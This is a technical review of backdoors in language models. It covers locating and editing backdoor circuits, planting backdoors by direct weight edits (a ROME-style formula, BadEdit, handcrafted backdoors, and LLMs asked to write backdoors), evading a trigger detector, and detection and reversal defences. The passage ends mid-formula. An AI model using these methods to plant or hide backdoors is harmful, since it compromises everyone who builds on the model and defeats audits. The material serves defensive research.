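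Mean-ablating any one of the three MLP layers reduced the score to zero in both models. Ablating the first attention layer also reduced it to zero but made the output incoherent. Ablating the second attention layer raised the score to 0.44 in the two-sentiment model and 0.63 in the other, so this layer seems to have been suppressing the backdoor.

Other tests only partly agreed with the ablation results. When Lamparth and Reuel applied the logit lens to the three-sentiment model, the first MLP layer's output at the trigger mapped only to negative words, and the third layer's output mapped mostly to negative words. The second layer's output mapped only to positive words, even though ablating that layer also stopped the backdoor. Activation patching was inconclusive because inserting activations from two positive words removed nearly all the negativity whichever layer they patched, including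 the attention layers.

They also trained models while keeping the MLP layers fixed. These models still learned a weak backdoor, although training took 50% longer and the negativity score was 60% lower. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently relies on the MLP layers to build the backdoor, but it can use other parts of the network when those layers are fixed.

### Restoring the backdoor with a simple replacement

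Lamparth and Reuel then replaced one or two MLP layers with PCP ablations, using one direction per layer in the two-sentiment model and two per layer in the other model. They used an automatic search to find the scaling factors that brought the negativity scores closest to those of the unedited model.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | Layer 1 replaced | Layer 3 replaced | Both replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
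| Two sentiments | Negativity, positive word + trigger | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Two sentiments | Validation loss | 5.46 | 6.25 | 5.46 | 6.06 |
| Three sentiments | Negativity, positive word + trigger | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Three sentiments | Negativity, neutral word + trigger | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Three sentiments | Negativity, positive + negative word | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
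| Three sentiments | Validation loss | 5.50 | 6.21 | 5.50 | 5.79 |

The replacements restored the backdoor almost exactly. Some of this agreement is expected, because the search targeted these scores. But in the two-sentiment model with one layer replaced, the search could adjust only one number, and the scores on four types of input without the trigger were also correct.

Replacing the third layer did not raise the loss, but replacing the first raised it substantially. In the two-sentiment model, replacing the first layer raised the loss from 5.46 to 6.25, about the level expected from a model that ignores sentiment. If each word is one token and all words are equally common, a model that guesses evenly among all 500 words has a loss of ln 500, or 6.21. A model that correctly predicts the next word's sentiment and guesses evenly among the 250 words with that sentiment has a loss of ln 250,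 or 5.52. After the replacement, the model's ten highest-scoring words still had the right sentiment on the two-word tests, but the loss also depends on how the model spreads probability over other words and handles longer sequences.

### Changing the backdoor's strength and scope

Once the replacement of the first layer was in place, Lamparth and Reuel could adjust the backdoor by multiplying the scaling factor. In the two-sentiment model, this changed the response to the trigger smoothly:

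| Multiple of the fitted scaling factor | Negativity, positive word + trigger | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 5.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 6.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 6.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.42 | 6.28 |

The negativity scores for the other four types of input did not change. Changing one number could turn the backdoor off or make it stronger than the original, but the edited model's loss was always well above the unedited model's 5.46.

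The three-sentiment model had two scaling factors. Multiplying the first by −1.2 and the second by 0.5 had a much broader effect:

| Input | Unedited | Fitted replacement | Rescaled replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive + positive | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Neutral + neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative + positive | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Negative + negative | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
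| Positive + negative | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Positive + trigger | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Neutral + trigger | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Validation loss | 5.50 | 6.21 | 5.83 |

The edit changed the model's output on inputs without the trigger. After two negative words, the share of negative words in the top ten fell from 0.98 to 0.08, and after a positive and a negative word it fell from 0.86 to 0.02. The paper's caption to these results is therefore wrong to claim that the backdoor can vary "without affecting other input types". The main text correctly says that the edited model produces negative words almost only after the trigger. The edit did change the backdoor's scope, because an output that used to follow ordinary negative words now depends on the trigger, but it also destroyed one of the three behaviours the model had learned.

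When Lamparth and Reuel rescaled the replacement, validation loss fell from 6.21 to 5.83, even though the rescaling broke the model's response to negative words. An editor who chose between the two settings by loss alone would have picked the rescaled one.

To check that not just any replacement would produce such effects, they also replaced the second attention layer of the three-sentiment model, using four directions. After a positive word and the trigger, the score was 0.23 in the unedited model, 0.30 with all four scaling factors halved, and 0.26 with the first increased by half. This is some evidence that the MLP layers are special. But mean-ablating the same attention layer had raised the score to 0.63, so the layer can strongly affect the backdoor. A fairer test would have searched for the scaling factors that changed the backdoor most, and Wang and Veitch's results with randomly chosen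 attention heads show why such a search matters.

### Editing GPT-2 Medium

The larger model was GPT-2 Medium, which Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned on paragraphs from books. They poisoned some of the paragraphs by inserting a three-word phrase near the beginning and replacing a later sentence with an abusive online comment. Here, the ASR and the accidental trigger rate are average toxicity scores, not shares of successful attacks.

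Only the first MLP layer was essential to the backdoor, and the model also needed it to produce coherent text. Averaging out the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the ASR from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Doing so in layer 5 or any layer from 7 onward had little effect. Averaging out any attention layer except the first also had less effect.

They chose layers 2 and 3 for replacement, with two directions each:

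| Layers 2 and 3 | ASR | Accidental trigger rate | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Averaged out | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| PCP replacement, set to restore | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| PCP replacement, set to weaken | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |

Averaging out both layers lowered the ASR barely more than averaging out layer 3 alone, which had given an ASR of 0.13. The replacement then restored 0.07 of the 0.17 lost, or about two fifths. With different scaling factors, the replacement lowered the ASR further than averaging did. Even then, text after the trigger was more toxic than text without it (0.07 compared with 0.01), so the backdoor probably still had some effect. The paper gives no margins of error, so small differences are hard to interpret.

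Most of the increase in loss seems to come from losing two MLP layers, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In a copy of GPT-2 Medium that never had a backdoor, averaging out the same layers raised the loss from 3.35 to 3.43.

Lamparth and Reuel used this clean copy to test whether a replacement could also plant a backdoor. Replacing the two layers gave an ASR of only 0.03. When they also altered the embeddings of the trigger words, using part of the embedding of a swear word, the ASR rose to 0.06, with an accidental trigger rate of 0.01. They describe this as a weak backdoor and think the loss of general performance would deter real attackers.

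The result supports the paper's view that embeddings and early MLP layers work together, but the paper does not report an important control, in which only the embeddings are changed. Words whose embeddings resemble a swear word's might lead to slightly more toxic text even if no MLP layers are replaced.

### Why the replacement works better in the toy models

Lamparth and Reuel attribute the weaker results in GPT-2 Medium to the simplicity and linearity of the replacement. The toy task suits such a replacement unusually well. Two groups of activations, one for positive words and one for negative, differ mainly along a single line, and three groups lie roughly in a plane, which matches the number of directions each toy model needed. Sentiment is also almost the only thing that varies in the toy data, so it dominates the principal components. In ordinary text, topic or grammar may account for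 the most variation, and a direction that matters for the backdoor could rank too low to be among the two the replacement uses.

A linear replacement also can't respond only to a combination of words. Suppose each word of a three-word trigger adds 1 along some direction of the stream. A neuron with a bias of −2 outputs 1 when all three words are present and 0 when only one or two are. A replacement with scaling factor σ outputs 3σ for the full phrase and σ for a single word, so it responds weakly to parts of the trigger. Later layers might filter out these weak responses, which could be why the replacement partly works. In the toy models the trigger is a single word, so the problem doesn't arise.

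PCP ablation is also restricted because it reads and writes along the same directions. If A is the matrix that replaces the layer, and t and n are the directions for the trigger and for negative output, then n · At = t · An. The replacement therefore converts a trigger signal into negativity at the same rate as it converts negativity into a trigger signal. An ordinary MLP layer can convert a trigger signal into negativity without doing the reverse.

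Finally, the backdoor in GPT-2 Medium involves several layers that also help produce ordinary language. Lamparth and Reuel say that averaging out more MLP layers would weaken the backdoor further, but that linear replacements cannot recover more than two layers. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. An obvious first test would be to use more directions in the same two layers.

They caution that their evidence is empirical and does not establish necessary and sufficient conditions for a backdoor. They did not test larger models, stronger attacks or subtle changes in output such as political bias. They also exclude backdoors that an attacker plants by editing weights directly, which may differ from those that fine-tuning produces.

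### Later evidence on early layers and embeddings

Later studies agree more about where models detect a trigger than about which components then produce the output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared real language-switching triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Information that distinguished the real triggers formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through each network, roughly the same range as layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium. But in Gaperon, the signal then passed through attention heads that the model also used for ordinary French and German, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the last MLP layer made the final conversion into French.

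*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) supports the emphasis on embeddings. In a poisoned BERT text classifier, it zeroed the parameters that had changed most during poisoning, one layer at a time. Only changes in the word embeddings were closely connected to the backdoor, not those in the five lowest layers above them. The result for those five layers fits less well with the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-2. But BERT was classifying text rather than writing it, so it may have needed much less processing between recognising the trigger and choosing a label.

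### Later replacements and low-rank edits

A more precise edit is possible when the defender has the weights from before the attack. *ProjLens* (2026) studied the projector, the part of a multimodal model that converts image features into a form the language model can use. Let ΔW be the difference between the poisoned and clean weights. A standard decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts, of which the k largest are

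ΔW_k = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, for i from 1 to k.

Each part maps an input along v_i to an output along u_i. Subtracting ΔW_k from the poisoned weights weakens the backdoor, and adding it to the clean weights recreates the attack. According to *ProjLens*, subtracting one part is often enough to weaken the backdoor substantially.

This resembles what Lamparth and Reuel did, with two advantages. The input and output directions can differ, so the edit avoids the symmetry of PCP ablation. It also alters only what poisoning changed in the module, whereas PCP ablation discards the whole MLP layer.

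Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, edited adapters made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves an existing weight matrix W_0 unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to it:

W = W_0 + βBA.

Fu and Gao ran each adapted module on instructions with and without trigger-like suffixes and found the main direction in which its outputs differed. They then removed that direction from B. In a model with 500 million parameters, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4% to 0%, but brief retraining on five poisoned examples restored the backdoor.

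One direction per module was enough, but each of the 168 modules the adapter covered needed its own. When Fu and Gao used a shared direction for all modules with the same output width, the ASR was still 24.2%. This suggests that replacing only two layers may have limited Lamparth and Reuel as much as using two directions did. But on Spark-X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model, the method lowered the ASR only from 17.5% to 16.2%. Fu and Gao think the backdoor there was spread across more of the adapter's directions.

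A replacement can also be far more detailed than PCP ablation. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders on the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector x from a large set of learned directions d_j, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j.

Here b is a constant vector and each h_j is zero or positive. Because h_j is a non-linear function of x, a feature can stay at zero until the full trigger appears, which no feature of a PCP replacement can do.

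Antoun and colleagues first replaced the activation with its reconstruction and checked that the trigger still worked at least half the time. They switched off selected features only after this check, and counted any further fall in the trigger's success rate as an effect of the edit. Lamparth and Reuel similarly tried to restore the backdoor before altering it. Without such a check, an editor could mistake damage from a poor replacement for successful removal.

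When the residual stream at layer 15 was replaced with its reconstruction, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts. Switching off the selected features reduced this to 3%. Adding one feature on prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. Features in the attention and MLP outputs of the same layer could be used to detect the French trigger perfectly, but gave almost no control over the switch to French.

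The German backdoor was easy to suppress but hard to reproduce. In one experiment, switching off features reduced German output from 92% to 0%, but adding the best feature from the same kind of autoencoder had no effect on ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German for one direction to be enough to produce it. Similarly, in GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel could weaken a backdoor much more than they could restore it or plant a new one.

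An editor can reproduce a backdoor's output without having found the backdoor. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on data without the triggers, they found a feature that switched ordinary prompts to German 93% of the time. But the autoencoders' reconstruction stopped the real trigger from producing German at all. The feature could produce German without carrying the signal from the trigger. Similarly, a replacement module in a clean GPT-2 might produce toxic text through a different mechanism from a learned backdoor.

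Simplifying a module can activate a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes models that an attacker has trained so that the backdoor works only after someone replaces the final layer with a low-rank approximation.

### Freezing modules to prevent a backdoor

If a backdoor depends on changes to particular modules, a developer might prevent it by freezing those modules' weights during fine-tuning. Lamparth and Reuel tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium again on the same poisoned data. The attack success rate was 0.29 with nothing frozen and 0.10 with the embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 frozen. Freezing did not raise the validation loss, so it harmed the model's general performance much less than editing the model afterwards.

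Freezing a single MLP layer worked nearly as well. The ASR was 0.14 with layer 2 or 13 frozen and 0.12 with layer 16 or 22. In the mean-ablation tests, though, layers 9 to 24 had hardly mattered to the finished backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing a layer changes what the rest of the network learns, so the best layer to freeze need not be one that the backdoor depends on in a model trained without freezing.

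In all four tests, freezing a single MLP layer more than halved the ASR, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a small restriction. Lamparth and Reuel report one figure for each condition, so chance could also explain some of the reduction if the strength of the backdoor varies greatly between training runs. Repeating the unfrozen run several times would show whether it does.

They suggest that using LoRA only on attention layers should also make fine-tuning more resistant to backdoors, since it leaves every MLP layer unchanged. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, tested whether LoRA offers some protection more generally by fine-tuning a large version of BERT on poisoned data for six classification tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some tasks, though the two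 were about equal on one. Increasing the number of directions the adapter could use made it more vulnerable to backdoors. But LoRA was more easily damaged by randomly wrong labels, so the restriction that hinders a backdoor can make training less robust to other bad data.

But fine-tuning with LoRA can still plant a backdoor. Fu and Gao did so with 50 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, using adapters that changed less than 1% of each model's parameters. On held-out prompts with the original trigger, the backdoor worked every time in six of the seven configurations and half the time in the other. Their adapters covered both attention and MLP layers, so this result does not directly contradict the suggestion about attention alone.

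Other work restricts training further. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) builds on the finding that models learn the simple link between trigger and output faster than they learn the real task. Its method combines LoRA with changes that slow the learning of such simple patterns, and it reduces the average attack success rate (ASR) to below 15% across several datasets. It worked on models including GPT2-XL and Llama 2.

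All these methods assume the model is clean before fine-tuning starts. If an attacker has already put a backdoor in the original weights, freezing those weights preserves it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested LoRA on such models and found that the attack success rate (ASR) typically stayed near 100%.

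## Planting a backdoor by editing weights

An attacker who can change a model's weight file can add a backdoor without training the model on poisoned data. A network's output depends only on its architecture, weights and input, so someone who knew which weights to change could write in by hand any rule that training can produce. The hard part is finding those weights among millions or billions. For language models, one way to find them came from research on correcting facts.

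### An MLP layer as a store of associations

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats part of each MLP layer as a memory. The layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the residual stream at a token position into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. On this account, at the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the building and the value carries facts about it, such as its city.

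One matrix can hold many associations. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V. To store a new pair (k\*, v\*), an editor looks for the matrix Ŵ that disturbs the old pairs least, meaning that it minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so its rows are all multiples of one another and the edit is rank-one. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ multiplied by the dot product of C⁻¹k\* and k. Keys for which that product is zero keep their old values. C records which keys are common in ordinary use, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

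Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and C is the identity too. An editor wants the key (1, 0) to give (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and

Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now gives (0, 1.4). Its dot product with the edited key is 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change.

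If (0.6, 0.8) were extremely common in ordinary use, C would protect it. In the limit, the formula gives [[0, 0.75], [1, 0.25]], which returns (0.6, 0.8) unchanged and still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). However, the key (0, 1) now gives (0.75, 0.25). With only two dimensions, protecting one key means disturbing another. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes it easier to protect any one key without disturbing others, but the matrix also has to store many more associations.

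Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME, on this formula. On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Hase and colleagues later used ROME in their study of localisation.

A backdoor fits the same scheme. The trigger supplies the key, and the output the attacker wants determines the value. If the trigger is rare in ordinary text, its key probably overlaps little with common keys, so the edit can leave the model's behaviour on text without the trigger almost unchanged.

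### Overwriting a known trigger's association

A defender who knows the trigger could use the same formula to remove the backdoor. In the 2×2 example, applying the formula to the edited matrix with the key (1, 0) and its original value (1, 0) adds [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] and restores the identity exactly, including the output for (0.6, 0.8). A defender who doesn't know the original value has to pick a harmless one. Choosing (0, 0) gives the matrix [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which breaks the planted association but still changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), so some of the side effect remains.

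The repair can be exact in this example because the planted association is in one known matrix. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be spread over several layers, so overwriting the association in only one of them could leave the rest of the backdoor working.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studied small language models with backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning. The attack success rate was still 97% after every weight that a trigger detector had examined was restored to its value in the clean base model. No group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

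### Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

Researchers were editing weights directly before they applied the method to language models. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) built on the fact that single neurons can implement the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which can be combined into any rule. They applied this to already trained networks, in which many neurons respond to patterns that hardly affect the predictions. They strengthened the response of some of these neurons to the trigger and connected them to the class the attacker wanted.

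The tests covered four network designs on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the training data. The poisoning attacks used for comparison altered 5–20% of the training set.

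Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for five rounds on clean data. The handcrafted backdoors kept an ASR of 88–100%, compared with 82–100% for backdoors from poisoning. The attackers had arranged for the altered neurons to be inactive on clean inputs, so fine-tuning produced almost no gradient to change them. Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness in fine-tuning without pruning.

Fine-Pruning should in principle remove such neurons, but the attackers had avoided the quiet filters that it looks for. After pruning that cost 5 points of clean accuracy, the ASR was still 81–96%. That sounds like an advantage of handcrafting, but the comparison with poisoning is mixed:

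| Network and data | Trigger pattern | ASR after pruning, poisoned | ASR after pruning, handcrafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers | Random | 80% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | Square | 95% | 90% |
| Colour photographs | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| Colour photographs | Random | 96% | 82% |
| Colour photographs | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

On the photographs, pruning worked slightly better against the handcrafted backdoors than against the ordinary ones, and it failed against both.

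Hong and colleagues conclude that no defence will find and remove every backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the weights to avoid it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that defences designed for poisoning can fail when an attacker edits weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of undetectability is stronger, but it covers special constructions. Instead of inspection, Hong and colleagues suggest that whoever trains a model should supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed procedure. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because tiny variations in hardware arithmetic make training hard to reproduce. The proof would also have to cover the training data, since a model trained correctly on poisoned examples will still learn a backdoor.

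### BadEdit

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the key-value view to plant backdoors in language models. A backdoor is harder to store than a fact about one subject, because the trigger has to work in any sentence and the surrounding words change its key. *BadEdit* therefore computes keys and values from several sentences containing the trigger and combines them in one edit. It also uses a second set of associations, from the same sentences without the trigger, which helps preserve clean behaviour.

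The attack used 15 examples. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it took two minutes and changed about 2% of the weights. The table shows results for two classification tasks when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on the task's entire clean training set.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
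| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | Sentiment | 86.1% → 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | News topics | 61.2% → 60.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Sentiment | 92.7% → 92.6% | 100% | 89.3% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | News topics | 68.9% → 68.9% | 99.95% | 85.1% |

Accuracy without worked examples was also unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because accuracy had little room to fall. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 57.8% on the sentiment task, where guessing between two labels would give about 50%.

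Li and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors survived instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A backdoor that made the models state a particular wrong fact still worked more than 99% of the time. The success rate of one that made them negative about any topic fell from 96–97% to 82–84%. The backdoors probably persisted partly because their triggers were rare. Clean training data hardly ever contains such triggers, so training on it is unlikely to do much to change how the model responds to them.

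On question answering unrelated to the attack, GPT-2 XL matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time before the edit and 44.3% after it. Conventional poisoning with the full sentiment dataset lowered that score to 31.6%. But half of the examples in that dataset were poisoned, a far higher share than in Lamparth and Reuel's or Yu and colleagues' experiments, so an attack that poisoned fewer examples might do less damage.

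BadEdit was much more effective than Lamparth and Reuel's module replacement, which planted only a weak backdoor in GPT-2 Medium. But its success is little evidence of where a model would naturally store a backdoor. Li and colleagues chose the layers to edit by causal tracing, then found that edits in a wide range of middle layers also reached an attack success rate near 100%. Hase and colleagues had already found that facts, too, can be edited in a wide range of layers.

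GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models, and the attack may not carry over to newer ones. In the 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues, a different group, ran several attacks under the same conditions. They found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were less effective on modern open models.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) used gradients to choose small changes to the weights of 18 newer models of widely varying design. Changing about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) made the model produce a short marker in response to a trigger. On eight reference prompts without the trigger, the model's most likely next token never changed.

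These figures are not comparable with an attack success rate and a clean accuracy, because Tanveer counted an attack as successful if the exact target text appeared once in a single response, and testing with eight prompts can detect only large side effects. The attack failed or worked only partly on some models. On the smallest GPT-2, the edit disturbed ordinary outputs so much that it failed the study's test for stealth.

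### Language models that write the edit

All of these attacks needed a specialist to design the editing method. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues described "weight-space programming", in which a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and changes them according to instructions in ordinary language. They presented it as a way to repair and improve models. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* whether it could also plant backdoors.

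The researchers used five language models as editors: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three from Chinese developers. Each editor received the weights of a trained classifier and a description of the backdoor. The editors could not use examples from the task, run the classifier or compute gradients. The researchers tested each classifier only after the editor returned it, and the editor never saw the results.

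The three targets were a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 that classifies colour photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to sort news articles.

| Editor | Digits: ASR | Photographs: ASR | Photographs: clean accuracy | News: ASR | News: clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original classifier) | 0.6% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
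| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Ten of the 15 edited classifiers had an ASR of 100%, but only Astra succeeded on all three targets. The digit network's clean accuracy stayed at 95.0% whichever model edited it. This network was probably the easiest target because it works directly on pixels, and a trigger in a fixed corner always changes the same inputs. In a language model, an editor has to work out how a word's effect passes through many layers without being able to run the model.

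An edit can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% without creating a selective backdoor. The photograph classifier that DeepSeek edited also assigned the attacker's label to 24% of ordinary images from other classes, up from 1% before the edit. The edit had made the network more likely to choose that label in general, as well as making it respond to the trigger.

The size of an edit didn't predict its effect. Astra changed only six numbers in the digit network and about 119,000 (0.02%) in the news classifier. Hy4 changed 11.3 million numbers in the news classifier but failed to plant a backdoor. Of the successful edits to the photograph classifier, DeepSeek's was the smallest and did the most damage.

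Wang and colleagues lack complete records of how often each editor tried, failed or refused, so their results show what particular edited files did but can't be used to estimate how likely a new request is to succeed. The targets were small classifiers, each with a single trigger, and the news classifier chose among four labels instead of writing free text. The trigger always came at the end of the news article, which may have made it easier to handle. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning. The editors' explanations of their edits are also unverified, since nobody tested them with ablation or patching.

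Wang and colleagues also describe Lazarus, an attack from Microsoft Research that a coding assistant helped discover. Lazarus reprograms a few dormant neurons so that an AI agent takes harmful actions after a trigger. Unlike the edits in their own study, it requires a purpose-built procedure and observing the target model as it runs.

### What a download can verify

People who use open models often download the weights from a public site and never see how they were produced. The usual security checks do not test for backdoors. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and a match shows that the download is identical to the file the code describes. Tanveer points out that a checksum an attacker publishes alongside a malicious model will also match. A digital signature identifies the publisher but does not show how the model behaves.

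Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they would not help find a backdoor in the weights, which is only a set of slightly different numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model executes no malicious code when the trigger appears. Inspecting the training data would not help either if the attacker never used any. Attackers have a considerable incentive because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, one compromised model can affect everyone who builds on it.

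An edit is easiest to detect with a trusted copy of the original model. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of a known release, comparing the two reveals any change. The edit is harder to spot when the publisher has also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights.

### Detecting an edit

In the 2×2 example, subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]. Its rows are multiples of the edited key, (1, 0), and its columns are multiples of the change in output, (−1, 1), so the difference reveals most of the edit. When C is not the identity, the investigator also needs C to recover the key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* exploits this kind of leakage.

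*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reconstructs edited information from published weight updates. It suggests that auditors could use the technique to check that an update makes only the corrections its publisher claims. But it also presents a way to conceal the edited information without making the edit less effective, which an attacker could use.

An investigator without a trusted original has to judge whether the weights look abnormal. The identity matrix preserves the length of every vector, while the edited version stretches (1, 1) by a factor of about 1.4 and reduces (1, −1) to zero. Only someone who knows what the matrix should look like would find this suspicious. Hong and colleagues found that their handcrafted networks were difficult to identify with statistical tests for outliers.

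Tanveer's scanner, which can work without a reference copy, combines several signs, including unusual weights, candidate triggers and suspicious output. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five with backdoors "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The scanner was developed on these same models, so it could perform worse on new ones.

Khilar's detector requires the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it, but does not run the suspect model. It looks for tokens to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. Simple subtraction was not enough, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. With a correction for this overlap, the detector's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on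 two small models.

An attacker who knew about the detector could defeat it. When Khilar penalised the detector's signal during poisoning, the detector failed on all eight models, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. Khilar also limits the claim to backdoors planted by poisoned fine-tuning. Someone who edits the weights directly can choose where the evidence appears, so the 14 successes do not show how well the method would detect an edit like BadEdit.

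More research exists on detecting edited facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on the internal activations and output probabilities of two language models, and the classifiers reliably distinguished edited facts from unedited ones across four editing methods. An investigator still has to ask about the right fact, which for a backdoor means supplying the trigger. *Position* (2025) reports that detection remains difficult for some editing methods, especially when the test questions differ from those used to train the classifier. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that detectors worked well on the editing methods they were trained on but generalised poorly to others.

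### Reversing an edit

Researchers disagree about how easily a defender can undo a weight edit without the original model. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* describes such edits as persistent and difficult to reverse without the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, however, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified the answer an editor had inserted with up to 99% accuracy, using only the modified weights. They also reversed up to 94% of edits, with no further training and no information about what had changed.

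Those are the best figures across their tests, which involved edited facts, not backdoors. A single rank-one edit is relatively easy to reverse because it adds one pattern to one matrix. BadEdit uses many keys and spreads its changes over several layers in successive batches, so removing one prominent pattern from one matrix may leave much of the backdoor in place. Researchers could test this by applying the reversal method to models with planted backdoors and measuring the remaining ASR and clean accuracy.

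## What an edit does to the model's normal behaviour

An editor who has stopped a backdoor still has to find out what else the edit changed. As with pruned image classifiers, the harm to normal behaviour depends on whether the backdoor has its own components or shares them with the model's normal functions. Researchers have found backdoors close to each extreme.

### Backdoors with a part of their own

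*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes backdoors that an editor can remove with little effect on the model's normal behaviour. The experiments used two models that caption images and answer questions about them. The backdoors added the phrase "you have been hacked lol" to the output whenever an image contained the trigger.

The removal method, OrthoPurify, starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, ΔW = W − W_pre, where W_pre is the public version from before fine-tuning. It finds the input directions to which ΔW responds most strongly and compares them with those of a harmless fine-tune. In one of the models, most directions lay within 30° of the harmless ones, but in each of six attacks one direction was more than 70° away. If the columns of D are the out-of-place directions, the edit is

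W_new = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ,

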